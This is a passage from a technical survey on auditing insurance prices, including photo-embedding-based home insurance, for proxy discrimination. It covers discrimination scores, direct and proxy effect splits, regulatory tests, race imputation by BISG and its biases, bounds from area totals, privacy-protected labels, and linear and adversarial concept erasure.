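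The last step separates the photograph's contribution from existing proxy effects. If the average difference between the two prices is $12 per house with X alone and $20 with X and Z, the embedding has increased the proxy effect by $8. It could also reduce the effect, for example by recording roof damage that the first model had attributed to a neighbourhood's residents.

Repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the houses gives a range for the result. This range matters more for embeddings than for ordinary rating variables because the second model has to estimate how 32 or more numbers relate to cost in each group.

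### Distance from an admissible price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turned the comparison into a score between 0 and 1. Let x stand for all the permitted inputs, including the embedding. A price avoids proxy discrimination, in their definition, if it has the form

c + Σ v_d × μ(x, d)

where μ(x, d) is again the best-estimate price. The constant c and the weights v_d must be the same for every customer, and the weights must be zero or more and add up to at most 1. The set of admissible prices includes the discrimination-free price and a flat price for everyone, as well as mixtures of the two.

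The score for a price π is its squared distance from the nearest admissible price, as a share of the variation in π:

PD(π) = min E[(π(x) − c − Σ v_d μ(x, d))²] ÷ Var(π(x))

The formula takes the minimum over the permitted values of c and v. In world one the score is 1, because no part of the surcharge for flat roofs reflects a cost that the roof itself predicts within a group. In world two the score is 0. In the mixed world, half of the surcharge comes from inferring the group, but the score is only 0.25 because the formula squares the differences.

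For one policyholder, the measure is the price minus the nearest admissible price, in dollars or expected claims. For a portfolio, it is the score, which an auditor can also divide among inputs. Let Λ be the policyholder's difference. The share attributable to a set of inputs S is

PD_S = Var(E[Λ | x_S]) ÷ Var(π(x))

S can contain every number in an embedding, so the auditor does not have to interpret each one. A second version measures how much of the variation in Λ would be lost by averaging out S. When territory and the photograph contain overlapping information, the two versions can disagree and the shares may not add up to the total.

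The auditor needs the prices to be tested, along with claims, permitted inputs and D for enough customers to estimate μ(x, d). They do not need the pricing formula, which helps when a vendor keeps it secret. However, the auditor should remove the loading for expenses and profit before testing the prices. The preprint states that multiplying all prices by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, but its limit on the weights contradicts this. If the insurer in world two divided its prices by 0.6 to cover expenses, they would become $300 and $200, and the score would rise from 0 to 0.16 without any proxy discrimination.

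Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to an anonymous insurer's motor portfolio from around the turn of the century, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 policy-years. The insurer had recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it for pricing. One of the five ethnic groups had 0.36 claims a year per policy, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 for the others. The unaware price had a seemingly negligible score of 0.00277, but for some policies, many held by young drivers in the high-claim group, it exceeded the nearest admissible price by as much as 0.06 claims a year, about a quarter of the portfolio's average. As a benchmark, the researchers raised the high-claim group's assumed frequency by 0.02 claims a year, about 5.5%, which nearly doubled the score.

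### Splitting a price change

The score does not reveal what happens to the price when one fact about a customer changes. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, address this by using the customer's inputs twice:

ν(x, x′) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x′)

The first argument, x, determines the expected cost in each group. The second, x′, determines only how likely the customer is to belong to each group. When both are the same, ν is the unaware price. Changing input i in the first argument gives its direct effect, and changing it in the second gives its proxy effect:

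direct effect = ∂ν/∂xᵢ

proxy effect = ∂ν/∂x′ᵢ

With both derivatives taken at x′ = x, they add up to the full effect of the input on the unaware price. For two groups, the proxy effect becomes

∂P(D = 1 | x)/∂xᵢ × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

It is zero if the input does not help to predict the group or if the two groups have the same expected cost.

Derivatives apply to tiny changes, but Abootalebi and colleagues can also split a larger change into direct and proxy effects by adding up each effect along a straight line from the old inputs to the new ones. An auditor could use this to compare photographs of a house before and after a roof repair and learn how much of the price change came from a changed prediction about the residents. However, the points between two embeddings may not correspond to any possible photograph, so the pricing model could behave oddly there.

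The method needs claims, permitted inputs and D to fit two smooth models, one for cost in each group and one for the probability of belonging to each group. It then analyses the unaware price built from these models, so it does not directly test a commercial price that the insurer calculated another way. It gives the direct and proxy parts of any change for one policyholder, and the distribution or average of these parts for a portfolio.

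Both case studies concern gender, and proxy effects were weak in both. In a motor portfolio, women's expected claim amounts were about 33% lower than those of comparable men. But age was only slightly related to gender, so most of age's effect on price was direct. The researchers then created artificial data in which the link between age and gender was ten times steeper. The proxy effects grew about tenfold but were still generally smaller than the direct effects.

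The second study is closer to image pricing because the researchers converted eleven categorical rating variables into 65 continuous numbers. A model could predict gender from them with an AUC of 0.62. When the researchers changed one category at a time for 1,000 policyholders, the median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One influential category was associated with fewer claims, but customers in it were also more likely to be women, who had about 8% more claims than comparable men. The proxy effect therefore offset a little of the category's discount.

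### The actuarial toolbox

*A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026), published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, presents measures designed for insurers' routine checks. The toolbox calculates five benchmark prices for each customer. Three are the best-estimate price, the unaware price and the discrimination-free price, which the paper calls the aware premium. The fourth, the corrective premium, uses D to give each group a similar distribution of prices. The fifth, the hyperaware premium, approximates the corrective premium without using D directly.

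Their main measure of proxying, proxy vulnerability, is the unaware price minus the discrimination-free price. With two groups and portfolio weights, this equals

[P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1)] × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

The first factor is how far the inputs shift the estimate of the customer's group, which is roughly what a probe detects. The second is the difference in expected cost between the groups. Depending on that difference, the effect on the unaware price can be small despite a strong probe result or large despite a modest one.

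For an existing price π that does not use D directly, the toolbox also calculates an implied propensity:

[π(x) − μ(x, 0)] ÷ [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

This is the probability of belonging to group 1 that would produce the price. If it follows the customer's actual probability of belonging to that group, the price has the pattern of a proxy effect. The probability that would produce the price is undefined when the groups have the same expected cost.

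The toolbox requires claims, permitted inputs and an observed D for each customer. The second stage also requires the insurer's prices. Results for a single policyholder are in dollars. For a portfolio, a decision tree sorts customers into segments with high and low proxy vulnerability, so an actuary can see who is affected.

Côté and colleagues tested it on about 768,000 insured vehicles in Quebec from 2016 and 2017. They used a high-risk credit score as D because credit is related to income and race, although insurers could lawfully use it at the time. Leaving the score out of the prices would have given most customers a small rebate, while a minority could have paid 15% to 30% too much. The worst-affected segment in the tree, 1.6% of the portfolio, was drivers with less than three years' experience and no recorded property insurance. Their median overcharge was C$70, against average losses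 of C$540. The researchers tested a modified version of the insurer's prices, so the results do not show how the company treated its customers. They also did not account for uncertainty in the benchmark prices.

The roof example shows how the measures relate to one another. Here group A is the group with D = 1.

| | World one: group only | Mixed world | World two: roof only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on flat roof, without / with D | 60 / 0 | 60 / 30 | 60 / 60 |
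| Lindholm and colleagues' score | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Direct / proxy part of the flat-roof surcharge | $0 / $60 | $30 / $30 | $60 / $0 |
| Proxy vulnerability, flat / pitched | +$30 / −$30 | +$15 / −$15 | $0 / $0 |

The measures agree because they all start from the same expected costs by group. If an insurer estimates those costs badly, all the measures can be wrong at once.

### Matching tests to regulations

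Regulators have mostly proposed tests of prices. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) map these tests to named definitions of fairness. They focus on proxy discrimination and on conditional demographic parity, which requires equal prices for people in different groups who have the same approved risk factors. In practice, they test for equal average prices. The mapping is their own interpretation, and its New York rows refer to the January 2024 draft of the state's circular letter.

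| Regulatory test | Definition it appears to serve |
|---|---|
| Colorado draft: is there a significant price gap between groups, with approved controls? | Conditional demographic parity |
| Colorado draft: is that gap at least 5% of the average premium? | Conditional demographic parity with a tolerance |
| Colorado draft: does a variable's coefficient move when race enters? | Proxy discrimination |
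| New York draft: which variables drive disparities or act as proxies? | Proxy discrimination |
| New York draft: ratios and average differences between groups | Demographic parity, or the conditional version if the insurer adds controls |

Huang and Hooker's main criticism is statistical. A pricing algorithm usually gives the same quote for the same inputs, so the errors in a regression on prices come from the regression's simplified form, not from chance. The usual standard errors can be too large or too small. They recommend a robust, or "sandwich", formula that allows for this. When an auditor compares a coefficient with and without D, the two estimates also come from the same prices and tend to move together:

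Var(b − b′) = Var(b) + Var(b′) − 2 Cov(b, b′)

Leaving out the last term usually makes the shift look far less certain than it is.

They also propose reversing the burden of proof, so that an insurer would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the price gap lay within a tolerance set in advance. If the interval was too wide to decide, the auditor would report insufficient information and collect more data.

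A test of 34 Illinois car insurers compared quotes for one standard driver across 923 ZIP codes. Quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in ZIP codes where most residents belonged to minorities than in other ZIP codes with similar average losses. All 34 insurers failed the test, but the result depended heavily on the tolerance chosen. Seventeen stayed within the looser limit, a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, and failed only because the gap exceeded 5% of the average premium.

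To test for proxies, Huang and Hooker checked whether the coefficient on average losses changed when they added a marker for minority ZIP codes. None of the 34 changes was statistically significant with the usual formula, but with the corrected formula all of them were, and 16 exceeded the 10% threshold the researchers had chosen.

These 16 results are weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than they seem. The regression modeled the quoted price and controlled only for average losses and whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, so the minority marker could have picked up the effect of any other territory factor, whether or not claims justified that factor. The corrected formula makes the estimate of the shift more reliable, but an auditor still needs claim costs to interpret it. The data also describe ZIP codes rather than individual customers, and the loss figures are older than the quotes.

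### Removing the whole embedding

As a shortcut, an insurer might refit the pricing model without Z and compare prices, but this cannot separate the roof's effect from the group's because prices would change in the same way in both original roof worlds. In each, every house would be priced at $150, which is $30 less than before for flat roofs and $30 more for pitched roofs.

The shortcut can also miss a proxy. If territory reveals the same information about D as the photograph, refitting without Z may barely change prices because the model will put more weight on territory. The insurer would then see little effect from removing the image, even though prices still depended on information about D.

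Setting the embedding to zero without refitting the model creates a different problem. There may be no photograph whose embedding is all zeros, so the price could reflect how the model handles an unrealistic input. Replacing one customer's embedding with another's is more realistic, but it changes the information about the roof, trees and cars along with any information about D.

### What a causal claim requires

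The measures so far describe associations, and Lindholm and colleagues state that theirs does not depend on assumptions about cause. An association alone does not show that a photograph, or a resident's race, causes a higher price.

An auditor can edit the car out of a photograph, leave the rating variables unchanged, and run the encoder and pricing model again. If the price changes, the edit caused it. This does not show that the system was using race, because the car may also be a clue to income, and the editing may leave traces that affect the encoder.

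It is harder to tell what causes the claims. In world two, adding D leaves the roof's coefficient at 60, so the roof is not standing in for the group. But flat-roofed houses may also have older pipes, and the pipes may cause the damage, in which case replacing the roof would not reduce claims. Similarly, the coefficient of 100 on D in world one does not mean that belonging to group A causes leaks.

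Côté and colleagues recommend drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example has an arrow from a car's model to claim cost, and arrows from income to both credit history and claim cost. The graph shows that credit history can predict claims without causing them. To interpret their benchmark prices causally, they assume that neither unrecorded factors nor how customers came to be in the data distorts the relationships.

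The second assumption can fail in an ordinary portfolio. Suppose an insurer refuses leaky flat-roofed houses in districts where most residents belong to group B but accepts them elsewhere. Among its customers, group B's flat roofs will appear cheaper to insure than group A's, even if both cost the same to insure across the city as a whole. An analysis of the insurer's claims would attribute the difference to group membership.

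A causal claim also has to specify which routes from race to price it counts. If past discrimination had determined who could buy houses with pitched roofs in world two, the total effect of group membership would include the $36 gap in average prices, because group A ended up with more flat roofs. The effect through inference about the group would still be zero, because a flat roof adds the same cost for every owner. The claims that race affects the price and that the price does not use race could therefore both be true.

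## Auditing when no one has recorded the characteristic

When an insurer has no record of a protected characteristic, D, an auditor can estimate it, use neighbourhood totals, or persuade some customers to disclose it.

### Why insurers lack the data

The clearest legal limits on asking people about protected characteristics are in American lending. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that lenders may not collect race and ethnicity from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although they may for mortgages. As an exception, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, mention that a lender may invite applicants to answer voluntarily if they understand that the lender will use their answers only to check compliance and not to make its decision.

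The limits in insurance are less uniform. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites a Society of Actuaries report which found that insurers can collect such data under certain conditions, but that legal prohibitions, reluctant customers and worries about how insurers would use the answers often prevent it. In a 2024 circular letter, New York's insurance regulator said it does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected classes just to run a test. They may use the data they already have or infer the characteristic with accepted statistical methods, so they cannot easily cite missing race data as a reason not to test.

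In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sex is not on that list. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act also allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process these sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if that is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

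The Act's list of high-risk systems includes pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance. A European home insurer that prices from photographs therefore could not rely on Article 10(5) and would probably need consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending a similar permission to other AI systems. It is unclear whether that change has taken effect.

Insurers also have their own reasons not to ask about race. A race column would let a claimant's lawyer calculate price gaps directly, and the insurer could no longer claim not to know about them. Even if insurers asked, some customers would refuse to answer. Kallus and colleagues report that health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination.

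### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census tables of the racial make-up of each surname with census counts of where each group lives. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

where the sum runs over all groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of the whole of group r that lives in the area, which is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who belong to group r.

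Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname belong to the first of two groups and 60% to the second, and that members of the first group are three times as likely as members of the second to live on the customer's block. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the first group and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the second. The probability that the customer belongs to the first group is therefore 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67, compared with 0.4 from the surname alone.

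A variant called BIFSG also multiplies each product by P(f | r), the frequency of the customer's first name in the group. If that name is twice as common in the first group, the products become 2.4 and 0.6, and the probability rises to 0.80.

Both methods assume that surname, first name and area are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname often live near one another, which breaks this assumption. The methods also need a usable name and address for every customer, and they estimate only race and ethnicity, so an auditor studying disability or sexual orientation needs another method.

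BISG began in health research and became controversial in lending, where the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million in 2013. Critics questioned whether estimates of race could support a penalty of that size. Later studies of mortgages, where lenders record race, found that BISG tended to exaggerate gaps between groups.

### When the label and the photograph share an address

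Photographs create a further difficulty because the insurer finds them using the customer's address, which BISG also uses. Blier-Wong describes insurers attaching satellite embeddings to policies by location. A probe trained to predict BISG estimates from an embedding could therefore succeed by detecting the house's location, which determines part of the estimate.

Location does reveal something about residents, so this success would be partly real, but it could greatly misstate how much the photograph reveals. In the earlier example city, group A made up 60% of one district and 40% of the other. The embedding revealed only the district, so a probe for residents' true group had an AUC of 0.6. If surnames carry no information and the auditor labels each household with its more likely group, every household is labeled "A" in the first district and "not A" in the second. The probe then predicts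 these labels perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

Informative surnames weaken the effect and can reverse it. Suppose every surname is twice as common in one group as in the other. The label then depends only on the surname, because the surname outweighs the district. About 53% of households in the first district and 47% in the second get the label "A", and the probe's AUC is 0.53, which is below the true figure.

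Nobody appears to have measured this problem for image embeddings, so it is inferred from how the two methods work. It should be worst for embeddings that a model computes from coordinates alone, such as those of Holvoet and colleagues.

An auditor could estimate race from names only, leaving out the address, then test whether the image embedding predicts that estimate among houses on the same block. A positive result would be hard to explain by location, because the houses share a block, or by the surname itself, because photographs rarely show one. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because names alone are a crude guide to race and a single block has few houses.

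### How imputed race distorts a regression

Xin and colleagues measured how much error estimated race introduces into a regression on prices. They used 1,851,858 registered voters from the 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina with the most voters. The state's voter file records names, addresses and self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for that person's ZIP code, age and gender. The premiums came from a comparison website and were all for a careful driver with good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so race can be related to price only through ZIP code, age and gender.

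The researchers then used BIFSG to estimate each voter's race, labeled each voter with the most probable group, and ran the same regressions with reported race and with the labels. The figures are dollars a month above the premium for White voters.

| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | BIFSG label | Reported race, with controls | BIFSG label, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
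| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The controls are age, gender and the ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate. With the labels, the gap for Black voters is 29% too large without controls and 31% too large with them. The gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters are too small without controls and about right with them.

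Two errors pull in opposite directions. The first is mixing. Of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. BIFSG also labelled 140,072 Black voters as White, about a third of all Black voters in the data. The coefficient for a label is therefore an average of several groups' true effects:

expected coefficient for label j = Σ (people of group k labelled j × effect of group k) ÷ (people labelled j)

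With the reported-race effects, voters labelled Black are $2.08 above true White voters, and voters labelled White are $0.37 above them. The difference of $1.71 is well below the true $2.66. Xin and colleagues proved that mislabelling always shrinks the spread between groups if, for each pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. They describe the exchange between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, although 1.7 times as many Black voters were labelled White as White voters were labelled Black.

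The other error comes from the address. In ZIP codes where a group is over-represented, BIFSG labels too many people as members of it. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number that statewide proportions would predict, the overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but the averages in its table match this reading.) The people labelled Black are therefore more concentrated in heavily Black ZIP codes than Black voters are. Premiums were higher in those places, so the labels captured some of the premium difference between ZIP codes. After the researchers accounted for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining labelling errors were still correlated with the part of the premium that reported race did not explain.

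This study is the closest evidence on the shared-address problem, since its label and price both depend on the ZIP code. It probably shows the problem near its worst, because a real premium also reflects past claims, credit and the customer's own car or house, which would dilute the effect of location. The study used no photographs, and its census data described whole ZIP codes, whereas BISG can use much smaller areas.

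Errors of this size would matter in a test with a fixed threshold, such as the 5% price gap in Colorado's draft. Inflation of 29% would make a true gap of 4% look like 5.2%, which would trigger further testing. Mixing alone would make a true gap of 7% look like 4.5%, so no further testing would follow.

Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as diagnostic rather than as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also describe ways to improve the estimates. Some researchers train a second model to correct BISG's errors using neighbourhood income and similar facts. Others rescale the estimates to stop them undercounting minorities. A method called BIRDiE in effect compares people in the same area whose surnames suggest different races. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, area and other recorded facts are known. This assumption is plausible for a price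 that ignores surnames, but it could fail if surnames also separate recent immigrants from long-settled families and the two groups live in different kinds of houses.

### Weights instead of labels

An auditor can avoid some of these errors by keeping the probabilities instead of converting them to hard labels. A customer with a 70% chance of belonging to group A then counts as 0.7 of a person in group A's average and 0.3 of a person in group B's. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using invented loan data for two districts with 100 applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the rich district and 30% of the poor one, and the auditor knows only each applicant's district. The first two rows below are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third reverses the difference between neighbours in the second.

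| Approval rate in the rich district, A / B | Approval rate in the poor district, A / B | True gap | Gap with hard labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Hard labels exaggerate the gap in every row because they treat the whole rich district as group A. The weights are exact when neighbours from different groups have the same outcome. They overstate the gap when the group with the worse overall outcome does better than its neighbours, and understate it when that group also does worse within each district. Chen and colleagues derived the error in the estimated average for group A:

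error = −E[Cov(A, outcome | proxies)] ÷ P(A)

Here A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The proxies are the facts used to estimate race, such as name and area. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same proxies, members of the group tend to have higher or lower outcomes than non-members.

A test of both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 used the racial make-up of each census tract as the only proxy. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a hard label from 50% to 90% increased the bias in the estimated gaps and left 63% of applicants without a label.

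The formula shows a problem with using BISG weights to audit image-based prices. A territory factor applies equally to every house in a territory, so by itself it creates no price differences between neighbours that an audit using the weights would miss. Insurers buy photographs to distinguish between houses in the same territory. If an embedding raises prices for group A's houses relative to those next door, an audit using BISG weights will understate that effect.

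Chen and colleagues also note that the error disappears if the probabilities take account of every input to the pricing model, because customers with the same inputs pay the same price whatever their race, so the covariance is zero. For image-based pricing, this would mean estimating race from the rating variables X and the embedding Z together, which requires customers labelled by race.

### What totals for an area allow

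Sometimes an auditor knows only two totals for each area: how many houses belong to each group and how many houses the insurer prices high. For example, a block of 100 houses might have 60 that belong to group A and 40 that belong to group B, and the insurer might price 50 of the 100 high. Group B has only 40 houses, so at least 10 of the high prices must fall on group A, and all 50 could.

| | Group A houses priced high | Group B houses priced high | Gap, A minus B |
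|---|---|---|---|
| As few of group A as possible | 10 of 60 (17%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | −83 points |
| As many of group A as possible | 50 of 60 (83%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | +83 points |

The share of group A priced high can lie anywhere from 17% to 83%. In general, if a fraction p of the block belongs to the group and the insurer prices a fraction q of it high, that share lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) ÷ p and min(p, q) ÷ p

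Weighting by probability would give 50% for both groups, but the totals fit the other possibilities equally well.

These limits are the classical Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. Kallus and colleagues extended them to gaps between groups across many areas, or across any combination of proxies. They proved that the resulting range is as narrow as the data allow, so any figure inside it is consistent with everything the auditor has observed. More data of the same kind will not narrow the range to a single figure unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome.

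The range can still be useful in a segregated city. Suppose two blocks have the same number of houses. Group A makes up 95% of the first block, where the insurer prices 80% of the houses high, and 5% of the second, where it prices 20% high. Group B makes up the rest of each block. Between 75% and 85% of group A's houses then have high prices, compared with 15% to 25% of group B's. The auditor can therefore establish a gap of 50 to 70 percentage points without knowing any individual's race.

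Real proxies are often too weak to show which group fares better. Kallus and colleagues tried their method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range for the gap in approval rates contained both the true gap and zero, so an auditor could not have told which group had the higher rate. Income hardly helped once the county was known. The data had no surnames, which would have divided each county further and probably narrowed the ranges.

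The method worked better in a medical example. The researchers used data on 4,891 patients to examine a formula for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used genetic variants strongly related to both race and the right dose as proxies for race. With these proxies, the whole range of possible disparities for Asian patients was on one side of zero, so the formula was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did.

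A range for prices cannot show whether a feature is a proxy, because the price gaps were identical in the two worlds with flat and pitched roofs. The auditor would also need a range for each group's claim costs among houses with the same type of roof, and those ranges could easily be wide enough to fit both worlds.

### Ways to obtain some real answers

An auditor can learn much more with data on the characteristic itself, even if the data covers only some customers or contains deliberate errors. Auditors can also combine the methods below.

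| Method | Who learns customers' answers | Main assumption | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | The insurer or a survey company | People who answer resemble those who do not | Refusals linked to race or price |
| Trusted third party | The third party | It has correct labels and matches them to the right customers | Wrong matches, or a breach of trust |
| Privacy-protected labels | Nobody, with certainty | The added errors are random and their rate is known | Lost precision, or a wrong error rate |
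| Network with partly missing labels | Whoever holds the answers | Missing answers depend only on recorded facts | Too few answers, or refusals linked to race |

A voluntary survey is the most direct method, and it can cover religion or disability as well as race. Suppose an insurer prices 50% of group A's houses high and 30% of group B's. With 400 answers from each group, the estimated gap of 20 points has a margin of random error of about 7 points either way. Refusals can distort the estimate more. If people in group A with high prices answer half as often as others in the group, only 33% of group A's answers will come from houses priced high. The apparent gap then falls to 3 points, and sending out more questionnaires will not correct it.

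A trusted third party can keep customers' answers about the protected characteristic from the insurer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes an arrangement in which the insurer sends its claims and permitted inputs, which it may first transform, to an outside organisation that holds D. The organisation estimates the expected cost for each group and calculates the discrimination-free price. For each customer, it returns the estimates for every group, so the insurer does not learn which group the customer belongs to. The arrangement leaves open how the organisation gets its labels, and customers may be no more willing to tell it their race than to tell the insurer. In the EU, the arrangement could also be hard to fit within Article 10(5) of the AI Act, because of the ban on passing sensitive data to others.

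Customers may be more willing to answer if nobody can be sure that an answer is true. In randomised response, a device reports each person's real group with probability π and otherwise reports another group at random. For k groups, the paper sets

π = e^ε ÷ (k − 1 + e^ε)

where a smaller ε means more privacy. With two groups and π = 0.9, ε is about 2.2, and a report can change the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of nine at most.

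An auditor who knows π can correct for the errors on average. Suppose the two groups are the same size, group A's houses cost $200 a year to insure, group B's cost $100, and π is 0.8. People reported as A then cost $180 on average, and people reported as B cost $120. Dividing the $60 difference by 2π − 1, which is 0.6, gives the true difference of $100. But the division magnifies random error, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many customers to get the same precision as with error-free reports, or about six times as many if π is 0.7.

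Underestimating π distorts the estimated gap more than overestimating it by the same amount. An auditor who believes that π is 0.7 divides by 0.4 and gets a gap of $150, while one who believes that it is 0.9 divides by 0.8 and gets $75. The paper found the same asymmetry in simulated claims and in 1,338 American health insurance records with sex as the characteristic. Where π is unknown, the paper proposes estimating it from an "anchor point", a set of inputs for which the true group is certain. In the health records, these estimates were too low at all three error rates tested. If the characteristic is race and the inputs describe houses, an anchor point may be hard to find.

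The paper suggests that its method could also handle labels imputed from other data, which would include BISG estimates. But the method requires the labels' errors to be unrelated to the customer's other inputs and claims, and Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG's errors vary with the racial make-up of the ZIP code and are correlated with prices. Applying the correction to such labels could therefore give an answer that looks precise but is wrong.

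Lindholm and colleagues developed a neural network for when only some customers have disclosed the protected characteristic. One part predicts each group's expected cost from the permitted inputs, and another predicts the probability that the customer belongs to each group. The network multiplies each group's expected cost by its probability and adds the results to get the unaware price, which it compares with actual claims. Customers who haven't disclosed the characteristic can still be included in the training data because their claims are known.

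In a simulation of 100,000 health policies with sex as the characteristic, the researchers compared this network with an ordinary one trained only on customers whose sex was known. The new network estimated discrimination-free prices more accurately when fewer than about half of the answers were available. The researchers also tested removing 90% of the answers from smokers aged 45 or under, most of whom were women, and 70% from everyone else. The ordinary network's data then implied that 40% of all customers were women, while the new network correctly estimated 45%.

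Age and smoking were both recorded in that simulation, so the network could adjust for the uneven answers. The paper does not test refusals that depend on the protected characteristic itself, which seem likely when the question is about race. Suppose that in the world where only the group affects claims, group A answers half as often as group B. Group A owns 80% of the flat-roofed houses but gives only 67% of the answers from them. With costs of $200 for group A and $100 for group B, an auditor relying on those answers would expect claims on flat-roofed houses to average $167, but they actually average $180. A careful auditor would see from the $13 difference that something was wrong, although a poor estimate of either group's costs could produce the same difference.

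## Removing a characteristic from an embedding

An insurer with enough labels to detect a protected characteristic, D, in an embedding can also use those labels to try to remove it. Like leaving a race column out of the pricing model, this is a form of exclusion, but it changes the embedding, Z, so that it carries less information about race. The Quebec City researchers did something similar to the photographs when they masked people. Concept erasure works later, on the encoder's output, and aims to stop a given class of probes from predicting D.

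### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a linear method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a simple fact. If every number in the embedding has the same average in both groups, no linear probe can do better, by the usual measures of training error, than one that gives everyone the same prediction. Equal averages also mean that each number has zero covariance with D. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new embeddings:

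1. Calculate the average of each number, how the numbers vary together, and the covariance of each number with D.
2. Rescale the embedding so that its numbers are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
3. Flatten the direction that correlates with D.
4. Undo the rescaling.

For a characteristic with two groups, the steps reduce to one formula:

r(z) = z − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) ÷ cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here m is the average embedding, Σ is the table of variances and covariances among an embedding's numbers, and c lists each number's covariance with D. The numerator is a linear regression's prediction of D minus the average prediction. LEACE subtracts a multiple of that difference from every number that correlates with D.

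In a simple example, an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Their covariances with D are 0.2 and 0.1. The formula replaces z₁ with 0 and z₂ with z₂ − 0.5z₁, so a house with the numbers 1.2 and 0.9 ends up with 0 and 0.3. LEACE keeps the part of z₂ that is uncorrelated with z₁, because z₂ correlated with D only through its correlation with z₁.

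The insurer needs D to estimate c, but only for a sample of houses. It can then apply the formula to any photograph without knowing who lives there. Random errors in the labels add noise but no bias. If a randomised-response device misreports 20% of people, all the covariances shrink by the same factor, and the formula depends only on the ratios between them. Estimates of race from names and addresses are riskier because their errors vary by neighbourhood, as photographs do. LEACE would remove the embedding's correlation with the estimate but could leave part of its correlation with race.

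The guarantee holds exactly only for the houses in that sample. He and colleagues calculate that, on new data, the squared difference that remains between the groups' averages grows with the length of the embedding and shrinks as the sample gets larger. A few thousand labels might be enough for an embedding of 32 numbers but would be much less reliable for one of 768.

Even a pricing GLM is not fully linear, because it takes the exponential of each weighted sum. LEACE gives the groups the same average sum, but their average rating factors can still differ. Suppose the embedding adds 0.5 to the sum for half of group A's houses, subtracts 0.5 for the other half, and adds nothing for group B's. The embedding's average contribution is 0 in both groups, but the average rating factor is 1.13 for group A and 1 for group B. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) proposes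 correcting the GLM's fitting procedure as well as the embedding.

Refitting a model after erasure, as an insurer normally would, can also bring back some of the disparity. *LEACE* reports a test on embeddings of short biographies in which removing gender lowered a classifier's accuracy in predicting people's professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

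### Adversarial removal

An older approach trains the encoder to hide D in the first place. A probe, called the adversary, learns to predict D from the embedding while the encoder learns its main task and also learns to make the adversary fail. The encoder minimises

task error − λ × adversary's error

where λ controls how strongly it tries to hide D.

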